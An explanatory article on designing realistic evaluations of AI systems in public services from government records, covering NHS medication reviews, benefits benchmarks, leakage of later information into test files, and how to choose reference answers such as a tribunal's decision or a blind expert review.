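# Building realistic evaluations of AI in public services from government administrative data

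## What are administrative data, and why test AI on them?

Administrative data are the records that a public body creates while running a service, such as prescriptions, benefit claims, school enrolments and court hearings. The UK's national statistics office, the ONS, says they are called administrative because organisations collect them for their own administrative or operational purposes. Researchers may use the records later. Public bodies must keep them to do their daily work and monitor how well they do it, according to *Getting started with administrative data*, an introduction from ADR UK, the partnership that gives researchers access to de-identified government records in the UK.

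Public bodies now also use artificial intelligence for some of the work that these records document. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can read and write language. A file on a past case preserves much of the information an official had, and often the decision that followed. A tester can give the same file to an AI system to see how it performs before it is used on live cases. The files can also show whom the system's errors would harm. Surveys depend on people who agree to take part and can miss whole groups, whereas administrative data include everyone who comes into contact with a service, as ADR UK's *What is administrative data?* points out. The data still leave out people who never applied for the service.

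### Three kinds of record

According to the NHS's *What's in your GP record*, a GP record holds a patient's prescriptions, allergies, vaccinations, diagnoses, test results, appointment notes and hospital letters. It leaves out anything that hospitals, dentists and opticians have not sent to the surgery. Doctors and nurses write most of it as they work, to help them treat the patient. The systems that hold these records also handle prescribing and patient registration, according to NHS England's *Purpose of the GP electronic health record*. These records get long. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) counted a median of 666 coded events per adult in Cheshire and Merseyside, and more than 31,000 for one person.

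To start an unemployment claim, the claimant fills in a form with their last employer, dates of work, earnings and the reason the job ended. In the United States, the agency also asks the employer, who may say the claimant quit when the claimant reported being laid off. An adjudicator, the official who decides whether a claim meets the rules, adds interview notes and a written decision. The agency compiles this file to decide whether to pay and to defend that decision on appeal.

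A bail file is kept so that a judge can quickly decide where a defendant waits for trial. Police and prosecutors record the charge, an account of the arrest and the defendant's criminal history, including any missed court dates. The judge then adds an order for release, release with conditions, or detention until trial. Court staff later note whether a released defendant returned to court.

The records these people produce are messier than questions written for a test. A GP record may list the same drug twice because no single tablet gives the intended dose. A claim file may contain two honest accounts that cannot both be true. The official's decision may also have been wrong, which complicates using it as the right answer. An AI system in a public service would encounter records like these from the start.

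### How a test keeps score

An evaluation, or test, is a planned measurement of how an AI system performs on defined tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems on equal terms. Scorers judge a system's output against a reference answer, which much of the literature calls ground truth. A retrospective test uses past cases, and the system's output affects nobody.

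In a retrospective test, Normand and colleagues, a team led from the UK government's AI unit, gave an LLM the coded histories of 277 patients and asked it to find medication problems that needed action. An experienced clinician then reviewed every case, and the clinician's judgement served as the reference answer.

| | System flagged a problem | System flagged nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician found a problem | 206 | 0 | 206 |
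| Clinician found no problem | 12 | 59 | 71 |

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the system flags, here 206 out of 206, or 100%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged, here 59 out of 71, or 83.1%. The specificity figure is rough because it is based on only 71 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 72.7% to 90.1%. Both figures measure only whether the system raised a flag, so a flag counts as correct even if the system got part of the problem wrong.

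A GP also cannot work out from the two rates alone what share of the flags are correct. That share depends on how common medication problems are, and the researchers had deliberately picked many high-risk patients, so about three in four had one. If 100 in 1,000 patients had a medication problem, the system would raise 100 correct flags and about 152 false ones at the same sensitivity and specificity.

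### What existing benchmarks leave out

There are thousands of benchmarks for LLMs. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, a review published in January 2026, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues looked for ones that would suit a public body. They considered only benchmarks for agents, meaning LLM systems that use tools and carry out several steps with little supervision.

They took their criteria from seven theories of public administration, automation and related fields. A benchmark should consist of linked tasks, in which one step depends on the output of another, as when a caseworker gathers evidence, applies a rule and then writes the letter. The tasks should be realistic, meaning actual work with its usual context and constraints, and should occur in the public sector or fall under the same legal and procedural demands. The benchmark should also report what the system costs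 to run and how fair it is, meaning how its performance differs between groups of people.

Past failures help explain the demand for linked tasks. The review cites work on the Dutch benefits scandal and on MIDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims. This work often attributes the failures to too much focus on the decision itself and neglect of the steps before and after it. A benchmark that tests only the decision would neglect the same steps.

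The team searched a preprint server and the proceedings of major machine learning conferences for "LLM", "Benchmark" and "Agent", and had 1,312 papers after removing duplicates (their introduction gives 1,304). They labelled the papers with gpt-oss-120b, an LLM that anyone can download and run. For each criterion, the model wrote a short analysis and then answered yes, no or unknown. The team also labelled 54 of the papers by hand, two people to a paper, and revised their definitions and instructions over three rounds.

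No benchmark met every criterion. Only 1.9% of papers reported a fairness measure and 20.7% reported cost. One paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither. Eight benchmarks combined linked tasks with public-sector relevance. They covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits claims or medical care.

Rystrøm and colleagues published the figures needed to judge how far machine-generated labels can be trusted. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, anything above 60% counts as moderate.

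| Criterion | Agreement between humans | Agreement between humans and LLM | Humans answered yes | LLM answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tasks | 62.6% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | 73.3% | 57.7% | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public sector | 73.2% | 79.3% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Cost | 64.4% | 100.0% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | 47.8% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

The model and the humans agreed poorly on linked tasks, and the model applied the "yes" label three times as often. The authors reply that a lenient labeller makes a negative result less likely, so theirs should stand. This is a fair defence for linked tasks and realism, but not for public-sector relevance, where the model was stricter than the humans and may have excluded papers that a person would have kept.

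The main finding still holds because it hardly depends on those labels. Only one paper reported both cost and fairness, so the finding would be wrong only if the review missed a benchmark that reported both and met every other criterion. The 1.9% figure is less certain, because the human labellers agreed least about fairness and the review checked only whether a paper reported some fairness measure, not whether the measure was suitable. Even if the true share were three times as high, it would be below 6%.

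The search terms set another limit. They would miss tests that a government ran and never published, and the screening removed plain question-and-answer benchmarks.

Newer benchmarks have closed part of the gap. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam and reported cost and social bias, but its tasks are general knowledge questions, simplifying text and summarising it. The city's experts rated ten values for the project and put knowledge of the organisation's own data among the lowest. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models for the German public sector, mostly on laws, court rulings and ministry publications, and did not test agents.

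*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) comes closer to casework. It tests ten LLM agents on four sets of invented working files, including a hospital's ward plan and a city's participatory budget. When told to summarise the files, the agents produced some output in 86% of runs but opened the substantive records in only half. The ten models are mostly small or more than a year old, so newer ones may well do better. The test is designed so that a public body can replace the invented records with its own.

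### How rarely health studies use patient data

Health care has far more published AI tests than any other public service, but most of them don't use real patient data either. Normand and colleagues write that only 5% of studies do. The figure comes from *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* by Bedi, Liu and colleagues (preprint April 2024, later published in *JAMA*). Three reviewers sorted 519 studies dated between January 2022 and 19 February 2024. The largest group, 44.5%, tested medical knowledge, such as by using licensing exam questions. Only one study (0.2%) tested writing prescriptions. Almost all the studies measured accuracy, and 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity.

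So the 5% figure describes work from the period around ChatGPT's launch, and it was nearly two years old when the NHS study repeated it. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048 (just under 23%) used real patient data. The share has probably risen, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Bedi and colleagues included preprints, while Chen and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed studies in clinical medicine and used an LLM to help with the review. Of the 1,048 studies, 19 were prospective randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and track their outcomes.

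### Public bodies are not waiting

Some governments have begun deploying AI before this evidence is available. Several US states are bringing AI into their safety-net programmes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Florida's legislators included an AI system for checking food assistance eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini to streamline how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. In programmes like these, even a slightly misreported income can cause an eligible family to lose its benefits.

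Axios also spoke to Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an earlier algorithm that set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. Arkansas could have made at least a rough projection by running the algorithm over the files of people already receiving care, which would have been a simple retrospective test on administrative data.

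Germany's federal IT provider runs KIPITZ, an internal application that uses selected LLMs for administrative work. Dalerci and colleagues used the models in use there in April 2026 as a reference case for their benchmark. Amsterdam has a chat assistant for its staff. Kozachek and Srivastava cite an earlier survey of UK public-service professionals in which 45% said generative AI was in use in their area of work and 32% reported clear guidance on using it.

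### The most realistic cases are the most confidential

Testing on real case files is the obvious remedy, but the details that make a file realistic can also identify the person it describes. A rare diagnosis, the name of a small employer or the date of an arrest may be enough to pick out one person. Removing these details makes the file safer to share, but it also makes the test case different and often easier. Artificial records avoid this problem only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

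Normand and colleagues faced this at every stage. They had to work inside a trusted research environment, a controlled computer system that the sensitive records cannot leave. Their data contained codes but no free-text notes, which they think may have affected the model's reasoning. Only clinicians who already had access could review the cases, which is partly why one person judged all 277. The computers inside the environment could not run the largest models. The NHS team also lost access to the records on 8 November 2025, less than a month after finalising the design of its system. By contrast, anyone can download the Amsterdam benchmark's code and use it to test new models.

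## What can tests without personal records show?

A tester who cannot see case files can still use what governments publish about their services. Guidance pages set out who qualifies for a benefit, how to renew a licence and what to do after a refusal. The tester can use these pages to write questions from invented people and look up the right answers. Since the people are invented, the tests reveal no one's confidential information. These tests show whether a model can state the rules and apply them to a clearly described situation.

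### Questions written from GOV.UK

The main British example is CitizenQuery-UK, described in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). A team led from the Open Data Institute in London copied 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the government's website, and had an LLM called Qwen 2.5 write questions about each page, with answers drawn from the page. To make the questions sound natural, the team modelled the wording on posts in online forums, mostly Reddit. Each question has an invented asker with an age group, a level of education, an income and a home in one of the UK's four nations. The set has 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on subjects from Child Benefit to VAT.

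Three people checked the same sample of 100 pairs twice. That is less than half a percent of the set, so almost all the reference answers depend on whether Qwen read the page correctly.

To score each output, a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, splits it into separate claims and compares them with the facts in the reference answer. Precision is the share of claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the reference answer has 10 facts and a model makes 15 claims, 10 of them supported, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and the score is 0.80.

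A true claim counts against the model if the reference answer leaves it out. The measure is also meant to penalise repetition, but its formula counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. Ten rewordings of one fact would therefore score as well as ten separate facts.

The 11 models in the test answered from memory, without searching the web. Mean scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The medians were higher, mostly above 0.9, because most answers were nearly right and a minority were badly wrong. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and a mean of 0.81. Someone asking about their own benefits would struggle to tell whether the answer they received was nearly right or badly wrong.

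The answers were also long. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers made on average 17 more claims than the reference answers. When the researchers added three sample answers to the instructions, six models made fewer claims, but five of those six also scored lower.

### Models rarely decline to answer

Without the sample answers, the models declined between 0% and 1.4% of the questions. The software that detects refusals flags about 0.7% of proper answers by mistake, so most of these rates are hard to tell apart from zero. The Open Data Institute wrote in its summary that "no advice is better than bad advice", and Majithia and colleagues argue that models should acknowledge when they may be wrong.

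The benchmark supports only part of this argument. Every question in it has an answer on GOV.UK, so a perfect model would never decline to answer. The results show that models gave wrong answers when they could have declined, but not how they respond to questions that have no good answer.

Samson and colleagues tested for the City of Amsterdam whether models acknowledge when they can't properly answer a question. City staff had told them that a model may fail to answer as long as it is open about its limits, so the team scored what they call honesty separately from factual accuracy. They used 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, such as questions with a false premise or too little information. Other models drafted the prompts, and people checked and corrected them. Three LLMs then judged whether each output acknowledged the problem. GPT-5 had the highest factual score,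 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. The team ran the models with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the scores are dated because stronger models have since come out. They still show that a model can score high on factual accuracy and often fail to acknowledge problems with a question.

Residents notice this too. In *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), one user of a city's 311 chatbot, which handles non-emergency questions, described answers that were "somewhat close" but missed the question. Another asked how to get a business licence, a procedure that had changed in recent years, and got a link to general information.

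Declining to answer can also harm people, because someone who gets no answer may miss a deadline. GOV.UK Chat, a UK government assistant, answers only from GOV.UK guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, and some got no answer because their questions were too ambiguous, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The developers responded by having the assistant ask what the person meant, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

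Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers against the published guidance. Accuracy rose from 76% in the first measurement to 90% in the latest. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, which is stricter than CitizenQuery's partial credit. If the 90% applies only to questions that got an answer, about 79 in 100 questions within scope got an accurate answer.

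### Advice on US food assistance

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) is a harder test, because the answers depend on a person's circumstances and where they live. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built it with two non-profits, the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America. It covers SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, which has federal rules but is run by states and sometimes counties. The 459 questions reflect problems SNAP clients often face, and cover all 50 states and two territories. Each question has a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, validated by policy experts, with an average of between six and seven criteria per question. Vals AI uses 230 of the questions for its published scores.

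An LLM, GPT-5.5, plays the client and has background details about the case. The model under test answers and can ask the client for more information. Another LLM, Claude Opus 4.7, then decides which criteria the answer met.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 71.7% of the criteria. This is a share of criteria, not of questions, although Vals AI described it as giving correct answers 71.7% of the time. Missing a crucial eligibility rule counts the same as missing a minor warning.

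Vals AI has since replaced that version with a revised one. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 50 models with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. Claude Opus 5 was still first in late November on Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* page. The rise from 71.7% to 76.9% is not a reliable measure of progress because the revision also changed the scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.1% on the earlier version and 68.1% on the revised one. On the revised test alone, the best score has risen from 70.4%, set by Claude Fable 5, to 76.9%.

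The revision had a much larger effect on a finding that matters to anyone designing a service. Vals AI ran twelve models on both versions in four set-ups: with web search, with a conversation in place of a single reply, with both and with neither. Their average scores were:

| Set-up | June version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Web search only | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation only | 48.8% | 52.7% |
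| Both | 55.0% | 58.4% |

In the June version, a conversation added about 8 points and search about 7. In the revised version, a conversation added 24.5 points and search only 4.5. Neither version explains what changed. Conversation helps in both, but how much seems to depend heavily on how the test is built.

Vals AI attributes the gain to models asking follow-up questions as a good caseworker would, but the sample conversation it published suggests another possible cause. The conversation is about how long unspent benefits stay on a Missouri client's payment card. The notes given to the simulated client list five points a good answer should make, including Missouri's actual rule. The model under test asks the client nothing, but the client asks five follow-up questions, several of them on points in the notes. If other conversations run like this, part of the gain comes from a client who,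 unlike real claimants, knows what to ask and so steers the model towards what the judge is looking for.

The judge also makes mistakes. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 80.6% of 124 criteria, drawn from 20 outputs. It failed 15 criteria that the experts passed and passed 7 that they failed, so the published scores may be slightly too low. All 20 outputs came from GPT-5.5, so the comparison can't show whether a Claude judge favours Claude models, which hold the top two places.

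The leaderboard is useful for comparing cost and speed. Claude Opus 5 cost $3.95 and took 30 minutes per question, not counting the client's turns. MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.9% for 8 cents but took 37 minutes. GOV.UK Chat, which has a simpler job, answers in 10.7 seconds on average.

### Answers that a program computes

If the rules are precise enough, a tester can compute the reference answers without an LLM judge. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) did this for BeNYfits, a benchmark they introduced in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*. For each of 82 New York City programmes, from tax credits to air conditioner subsidies, they turned the published eligibility rules into a short piece of code that takes a household's details and returns eligible or not eligible. The model under test must find out those details by questioning a simulated resident.

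The programs also let the team choose test cases efficiently. Each program is written so that two households trigger the same lines of code only if they qualify, or fail to qualify, for the same reasons. The team generated 10,000 random households, then repeatedly added to the test set the household that triggered the most lines not yet covered. They needed only 56 households to cover every path that the 10,000 had taken. The paper's scores are for GPT-4o and models of its generation, so they are weak evidence about current models, but the method is still useful.

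Dalerci and colleagues tested the reliability of their German benchmark, MÖVE. They examined whether their LLM judges mark consistently and agree with one another, how precise the scores are, and how much the wording of a prompt changes them. They also checked how their private datasets, which models are unlikely to have seen in training, affect the rankings. A public body choosing between two models with similar scores needs this information, because the difference may be noise.

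### Cheap to publish, repeat and update

Tests built from guidance use invented cases, which testers can send to any model, including the largest closed ones, which run only on their owners' systems. The NHS medication study, which relied on confidential files, could not test the largest models. When a new model comes out, testers can rerun the invented cases within days, without applying for access.

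Anyone can also check the answers in CitizenQuery, because each one links to the GOV.UK page it is based on. Only people approved to see a confidential record can check a clinician's judgement of it.

Invented cases are also easy to vary. A tester can change only a claimant's age, from 59 to 60, and see whether the output changes as the rules require. A real case file records the claimant at only one age, and if a tester edits that age, the file no longer records what happened.

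Tests based on guidance can be updated when the rules change. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* gives an example of a rule change in SNAP. People are exempt from the general work requirements at 60, but under a new law a separate time limit for adults without dependants applies through age 64. A test written before that law would mark a correct answer wrong. With BeNYfits, someone would only have to edit the program for the affected rule. Majithia and colleagues expect parts of their benchmark to go out of date almost immediately and plan regular updates. They have also released software that builds a similar test from any government website. A file of past decisions cannot be updated this way, because officials made those decisions under the old law.

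Publishing a test risks models learning its questions in training. CitizenQuery therefore keeps one of its four datasets private, and Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues' *SNAP scenarios*, a 770-question test on food assistance, holds back 270 questions. Vals AI's benchmark is proprietary, which protects the questions but makes the marking harder for outsiders to check.

### What invented cases leave out

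Simulated claimants are more cooperative than real ones. The simulated SNAP client followed its instructions 99.89% of the time, so a model that asked a good question would usually get a reliable answer. Real claimants lose payslips, forget dates and misunderstand the form. An adjudicator then has to decide whether to wait for the missing document, ask someone else or rule without it, and none of these tests measures that decision.

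They also contain only the applicant's account, with no employer disputing why the job ended and no hospital letter contradicting the patient. Toles and colleagues removed phrases such as "may be eligible" from the New York rules because a program needs a definite answer, but officials have to interpret such phrases every day.

The mix of cases is also artificial. CitizenQuery generated nine pairs per page, so a page that hardly anyone reads counts as much as one that millions depend on. In Vals AI's test, California and New York supply a disproportionate share of the questions, and only 6 of the 230 concern overpayments or fraud. The mix can greatly change the share of answers that are "eligible". It was 48% in the 56 households that Toles and colleagues chose to cover the rules, but 15.5% in a second set of 25 households based on population statistics. Even in the second set, they drew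 most characteristics independently, so low income and poor housing coincide only by chance.

A tester can give invented people different ages and incomes, but cannot learn from them how many real claimants are in a situation that the model gets wrong. This limits what the tests can show about harm. Majithia and colleagues gave every question a persona, but report scores by model, not by type of asker.

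Some rules are missing from the guidance. Vals AI's experts found that every model struggled when the answer depended on the procedures of a state, county or local office, as it does in the Missouri question. Federal rules let a state remove unspent benefits either 274 days after it paid them or after 274 days without any activity on the account. The model searched for Missouri's choice, found that the state's policy memos were behind a password and advised spending each payment within nine months, which is safe under either rule. Its answer met three of the five criteria. Missouri's account records would show which rule the state uses, because they include the date it removed each unspent payment.

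## How does a case record become a test with a right answer?

Missouri's account records show what the state did with unspent benefits. To turn records like these into a test, someone has to choose a task, hide whatever came later and decide what counts as the right answer. In an invented example, Carol, who is 54 and has arthritis, claims Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit in England and Wales that helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. PIP has a daily living part and a mobility part, and each can pay nothing, a standard rate or an enhanced rate. Carol's dispute is about the daily living part. A health professional assesses her, and on 9 June 2025 a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refuses her claim. She asks the department to reconsider, without success, and appeals in September. In May 2026 a tribunal awards her the standard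 rate.

### Choose a task that staff do

Staff do much more than decide whether claimants like Carol qualify, so giving an AI system her file and asking for that decision would test only part of their work. The best way to learn what takes up their time is to watch them. Before choosing a task for *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) shadowed unemployment insurance staff in Colorado. Many adjudicators kept their own banks of questions, for example in Excel. When a claim needed following up, they searched the bank, pasted a question into the case system and edited it to fit. The team therefore built and tested a system that drafts follow-up questions and leaves the decision to the adjudicator.

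Following up with claimants matters for PIP too. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants for more evidence when they asked for a reconsideration. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January that year to 39% in December, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment: Official Statistics to April 2026*. A test on Carol's file should therefore accept an award at a stated rate, a refusal, or a list of questions to ask Carol first. Without the third option, the system would have to guess in a situation where a careful case manager would phone her.

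### Freeze the file

The system should see only what the case manager could see when she made the decision. Carol's file might contain these entries:

| Date | Entry | In the test? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2025 | Carol's form: on most mornings she can't do up buttons or lift a pan | Yes |
| 20 May | Assessment report: she can prepare a simple meal | Yes |
| 2 June | GP's letter about her hands, scanned on 12 June | No, the case manager never saw it |
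| 6 June | Case manager's note: "refusal letter drafted" | No, it gives away the decision |
| 9 June | Decision: no award | No, but it could be the reference answer |
| 14 August | Main condition changed from "arthritis" to "rheumatoid arthritis" | Only the earlier value |
| 7 May 2026 | Tribunal awards the standard rate | No, but it could be the reference answer |

The GP's letter shows why the date on a document isn't enough. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to fix the moment of prediction first, then use the time the system stored each item to decide what was available. The August change is harder to undo, because many databases keep only the latest value. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) states that final values cannot replace the ones staff saw earlier.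 If the database has no history of changes, the tester may have to drop the field.

Benefits law has its own freezing rule, which limits a tribunal to the circumstances at the time of DWP's decision but lets it hear new evidence about them. In *MU v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)*, decided in November 2025, the Upper Tribunal judge held that a tribunal could not use a claimant's improvement since DWP's decision as a reason to limit an award to a fixed period. The directions in *KH v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* invite further medical evidence, provided it concerns the circumstances at the time of the decision. So the tribunal could read the GP's letter about Carol's hands, but an AI system working from the frozen file could not.

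### Entries that give the answer away

Leakage occurs when a test file contains information that staff did not have when they made the decision. It makes a system look better than it would be on live cases. Ramadan and colleagues showed how large the effect can be using records of 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. They trained three simple models to predict which patients would die there from only the diagnosis codes for the same admission. Staff finalise these codes after the patient has left or died.

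The models scored about 0.97 on AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. The most useful codes included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on a code for a scratched cornea, perhaps because doctors record minor injuries when a patient is in no danger.

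The database's documentation warns against using the codes in this way, but 37 of 92 published models that predicted events within the same admission did so. A tester can apply Ramadan and colleagues' method to benefit files by training a simple model on one suspicious group of fields and checking whether it predicts the decision almost perfectly.

A single field can also cause a leak. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the paper's own model, which predicted deaths using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The model's inputs included the total length of stay, which nobody knows until discharge. Uddin and colleagues removed the field and replaced their earlier results.

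Free text is harder to clean. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that staff write about decisions before they formally make them. Filtering by date therefore misses some leaks. The note about Carol's refusal letter, for example, would pass the filter because it is dated three days before the decision. Searching for the word "refusal" would catch that note but miss one such as "no further evidence needed", which could reveal the decision almost as clearly.

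Some entries reflect staff judgement even though they aren't leaks. Yang and colleagues discuss a hospital tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers also excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The tool had apparently been picking up the doctors' suspicions. The comparison is imperfect because excluding predictions also changes which patients remain. In a similar check, a newer version's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

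Whether such entries belong in a test depends on when staff would use the system. If case managers would consult it after the assessment, the assessment report on Carol belongs in the file. If DWP wanted the system to sort claims before assessment, the report would have to be removed, along with anything the assessor prompted others to write.

### Pick the cases

A simple random sample resembles the caseload but may include only a few people from a small group. Testers therefore often use a stratified sample, dividing the cases into groups and drawing a set number from each. Magesh and colleagues drew 200 claims from 94,279 in which a worker had quit. They stratified by race, ethnicity, gender and language preference, and by what had happened during the claim, such as whether the employer had replied. They also excluded every claim that a participating adjudicator had originally worked on.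 Likewise, Carol's case manager should not take part in a test on Carol's file, because the manager may remember it.

If a tester draws extra cases from small groups, each of those cases must count for less in the overall result. For example, if Welsh speakers make up 1% of claimants but 20% of the sample, the tester would weight each Welsh speaker's case by one-twentieth and scale up the other cases to match their real share of claimants.

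The tester should also report which files she excluded. Files with missing pages or contradictory dates are hard to score, but case managers have to deal with them, and a system may do worse on them. Normand and colleagues excluded 23 of the 300 NHS patients they had selected, mainly because of data quality.

### Why the recorded decision is a poor answer

The easiest reference answer to obtain is the decision already in the file. The case manager refused Carol, so a system that refuses her is marked correct. A test scored this way measures how well a system imitates officials. If officials get 10% of cases wrong, a system that always gives the correct answer scores 90%, while one that copies every official decision, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

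Error rates in official decisions can be well above 10%. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates of 20–40% for US federal workers' compensation and 44% for refusals of food assistance, although the second figure also counts procedural errors. They also describe "benefits roulette", in which the outcome may depend more on which official handles a claim than on its facts.

An AI system can be scored against these errors, and it can also learn them in training. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (2026) describes models trained to reproduce clinicians' decisions and warns that they may have inherited the clinicians' blind spots. Clinicians often miss delirium, heart failure and depression in older patients, so a model that misses them too would match the record.

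Records may also lack the reasons for a decision, or contain codes that are less informative than they seem. Before their main study, Normand and colleagues looked for a right answer in the codes that NHS staff enter after a structured medication review, a planned check of everything a patient takes. Some codes indicate a problem, such as a recommendation to stop a drug, and others indicate that treatment should continue. If the codes were reliable, medications should change more often after reviews coded as finding a problem. Within three months, 30.8% of medications had changed after those reviews, compared with 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. There was no clear difference over shorter or longer periods either.

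The finding doesn't show which part of the record is at fault. Staff may choose codes carelessly, patients may refuse a change, or drugs may change for reasons unrelated to the review. In any of these cases, neither the code nor the later prescription is a safe reference answer, so the team relied on a clinician's judgement instead.

### Other ways to fix the reference answer

Suppose an AI system reads Carol's frozen file and suggests phoning her to ask what she can do in the mornings. Whether this counts as correct depends on where the tester gets the reference answer:

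| Source | Its answer in Carol's case | System's output |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded decision | Refuse | Wrong |
| Quality audit | Refusal follows the rules and gives reasons | Wrong |
| Appeal | Standard rate | Wrong |
| Fresh expert review | Ask about mornings | Right |
| Three reviewers | Two would ask, one would refuse | Right, by majority |
| Blind comparison | System's output is better than the refusal | Preferred |

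Quality audits are attractive because agencies already do them. In the US, state and federal teams review a random sample of unemployment decisions every quarter, checking that staff applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. Because the sample is random, it includes decisions nobody complained about. But an auditor who reads the decision first may be inclined to accept it if it is well argued. Auditors also tend to share the agency's reading of the rules, so an error in the agency's guidance could pass every audit.

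A tribunal is independent of DWP and can hear Carol in person. Its answers carry the most authority, but they cover only the unusual group of claimants whose appeals reach a hearing. From January 2021 to December 2025, DWP made 3.6 million initial PIP decisions after an assessment. Claimants appealed against 7% of them. Tribunals overturned 65% of those that reached a hearing, or 3% of all the initial decisions. The 3% may rise as pending appeals finish.

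Neither percentage is DWP's error rate. The 65% covers only people who persisted as far as a hearing, and the 3% counts every decision nobody appealed as correct. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, describes challenging a decision as long and daunting, and finds that many claimants give up. Those who give up may differ from Carol in health, confidence or access to advice. The Social Security Advisory Committee, in *Decision making and mandatory reconsideration* (2016), called overturn rates a key measure of accuracy but noted their limitations.

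Appeals are also one-sided, because claimants have no reason to appeal against an award that is too generous. This is a case of selective labels, where the outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision. A system that always recommended a higher award would agree with the tribunal in 65% of hearings, and the test could not measure how much public money it would waste. A test built only from hearings also leaves out some of the clearest errors, because in 19% of appeals DWP changed the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing.

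The reasons for successful appeals show which ones could serve as reference answers. Mims Davies, then a minister, gave figures for January 2021 to September 2023 in a written answer to Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment: Appeals* (2024). They cover about 86,600 overturned decisions:

| Main reason for overturning the decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 50,500 | 58% |
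| Convincing oral evidence | 29,400 | 34% |
| New written evidence | 900 | 1% |
| Other | 5,800 | 7% |

In the first group, the frozen file probably contains most of what the tribunal relied on, so the tribunal's decision is a fair answer to score against. In the second, the claimant said something at the hearing that persuaded the tribunal. A system cannot find that in the file, and the best response may be to ask for it. Carol is in this group, so it is unfair to score a system against the appeal row in her table. The sorting is rough because DWP recorded one reason per case when there may have been several.

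Appeals are also slow, and the rules can change before a case is decided. Social security appeals took 35 weeks on average in early 2026, up from 18 weeks at the start of 2013, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026). Since April 2026, most new PIP awards to people aged 25 or over run for four years, so an answer from 2025 about the length of an award may now be wrong.

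### Ask experts, and keep them blind

A fresh review avoids the delay and can cover any case, including refusals that nobody challenged. The expert reads the frozen file and writes down what should have happened. She must not know what did happen, because hindsight makes warning signs look obvious. In an example from Yang and colleagues, reviewers assess patients on the third day after a pancreas operation, using only what staff could see by 6 a.m. Files of patients who later developed complications are mixed with files of those who didn't, and the reviewers don't know which are which. A patient who was clearly off course that morning counts as off course even if she recovered by herself. Similarly, a refusal can be reasonable given what was in the file even if the claimant later wins.

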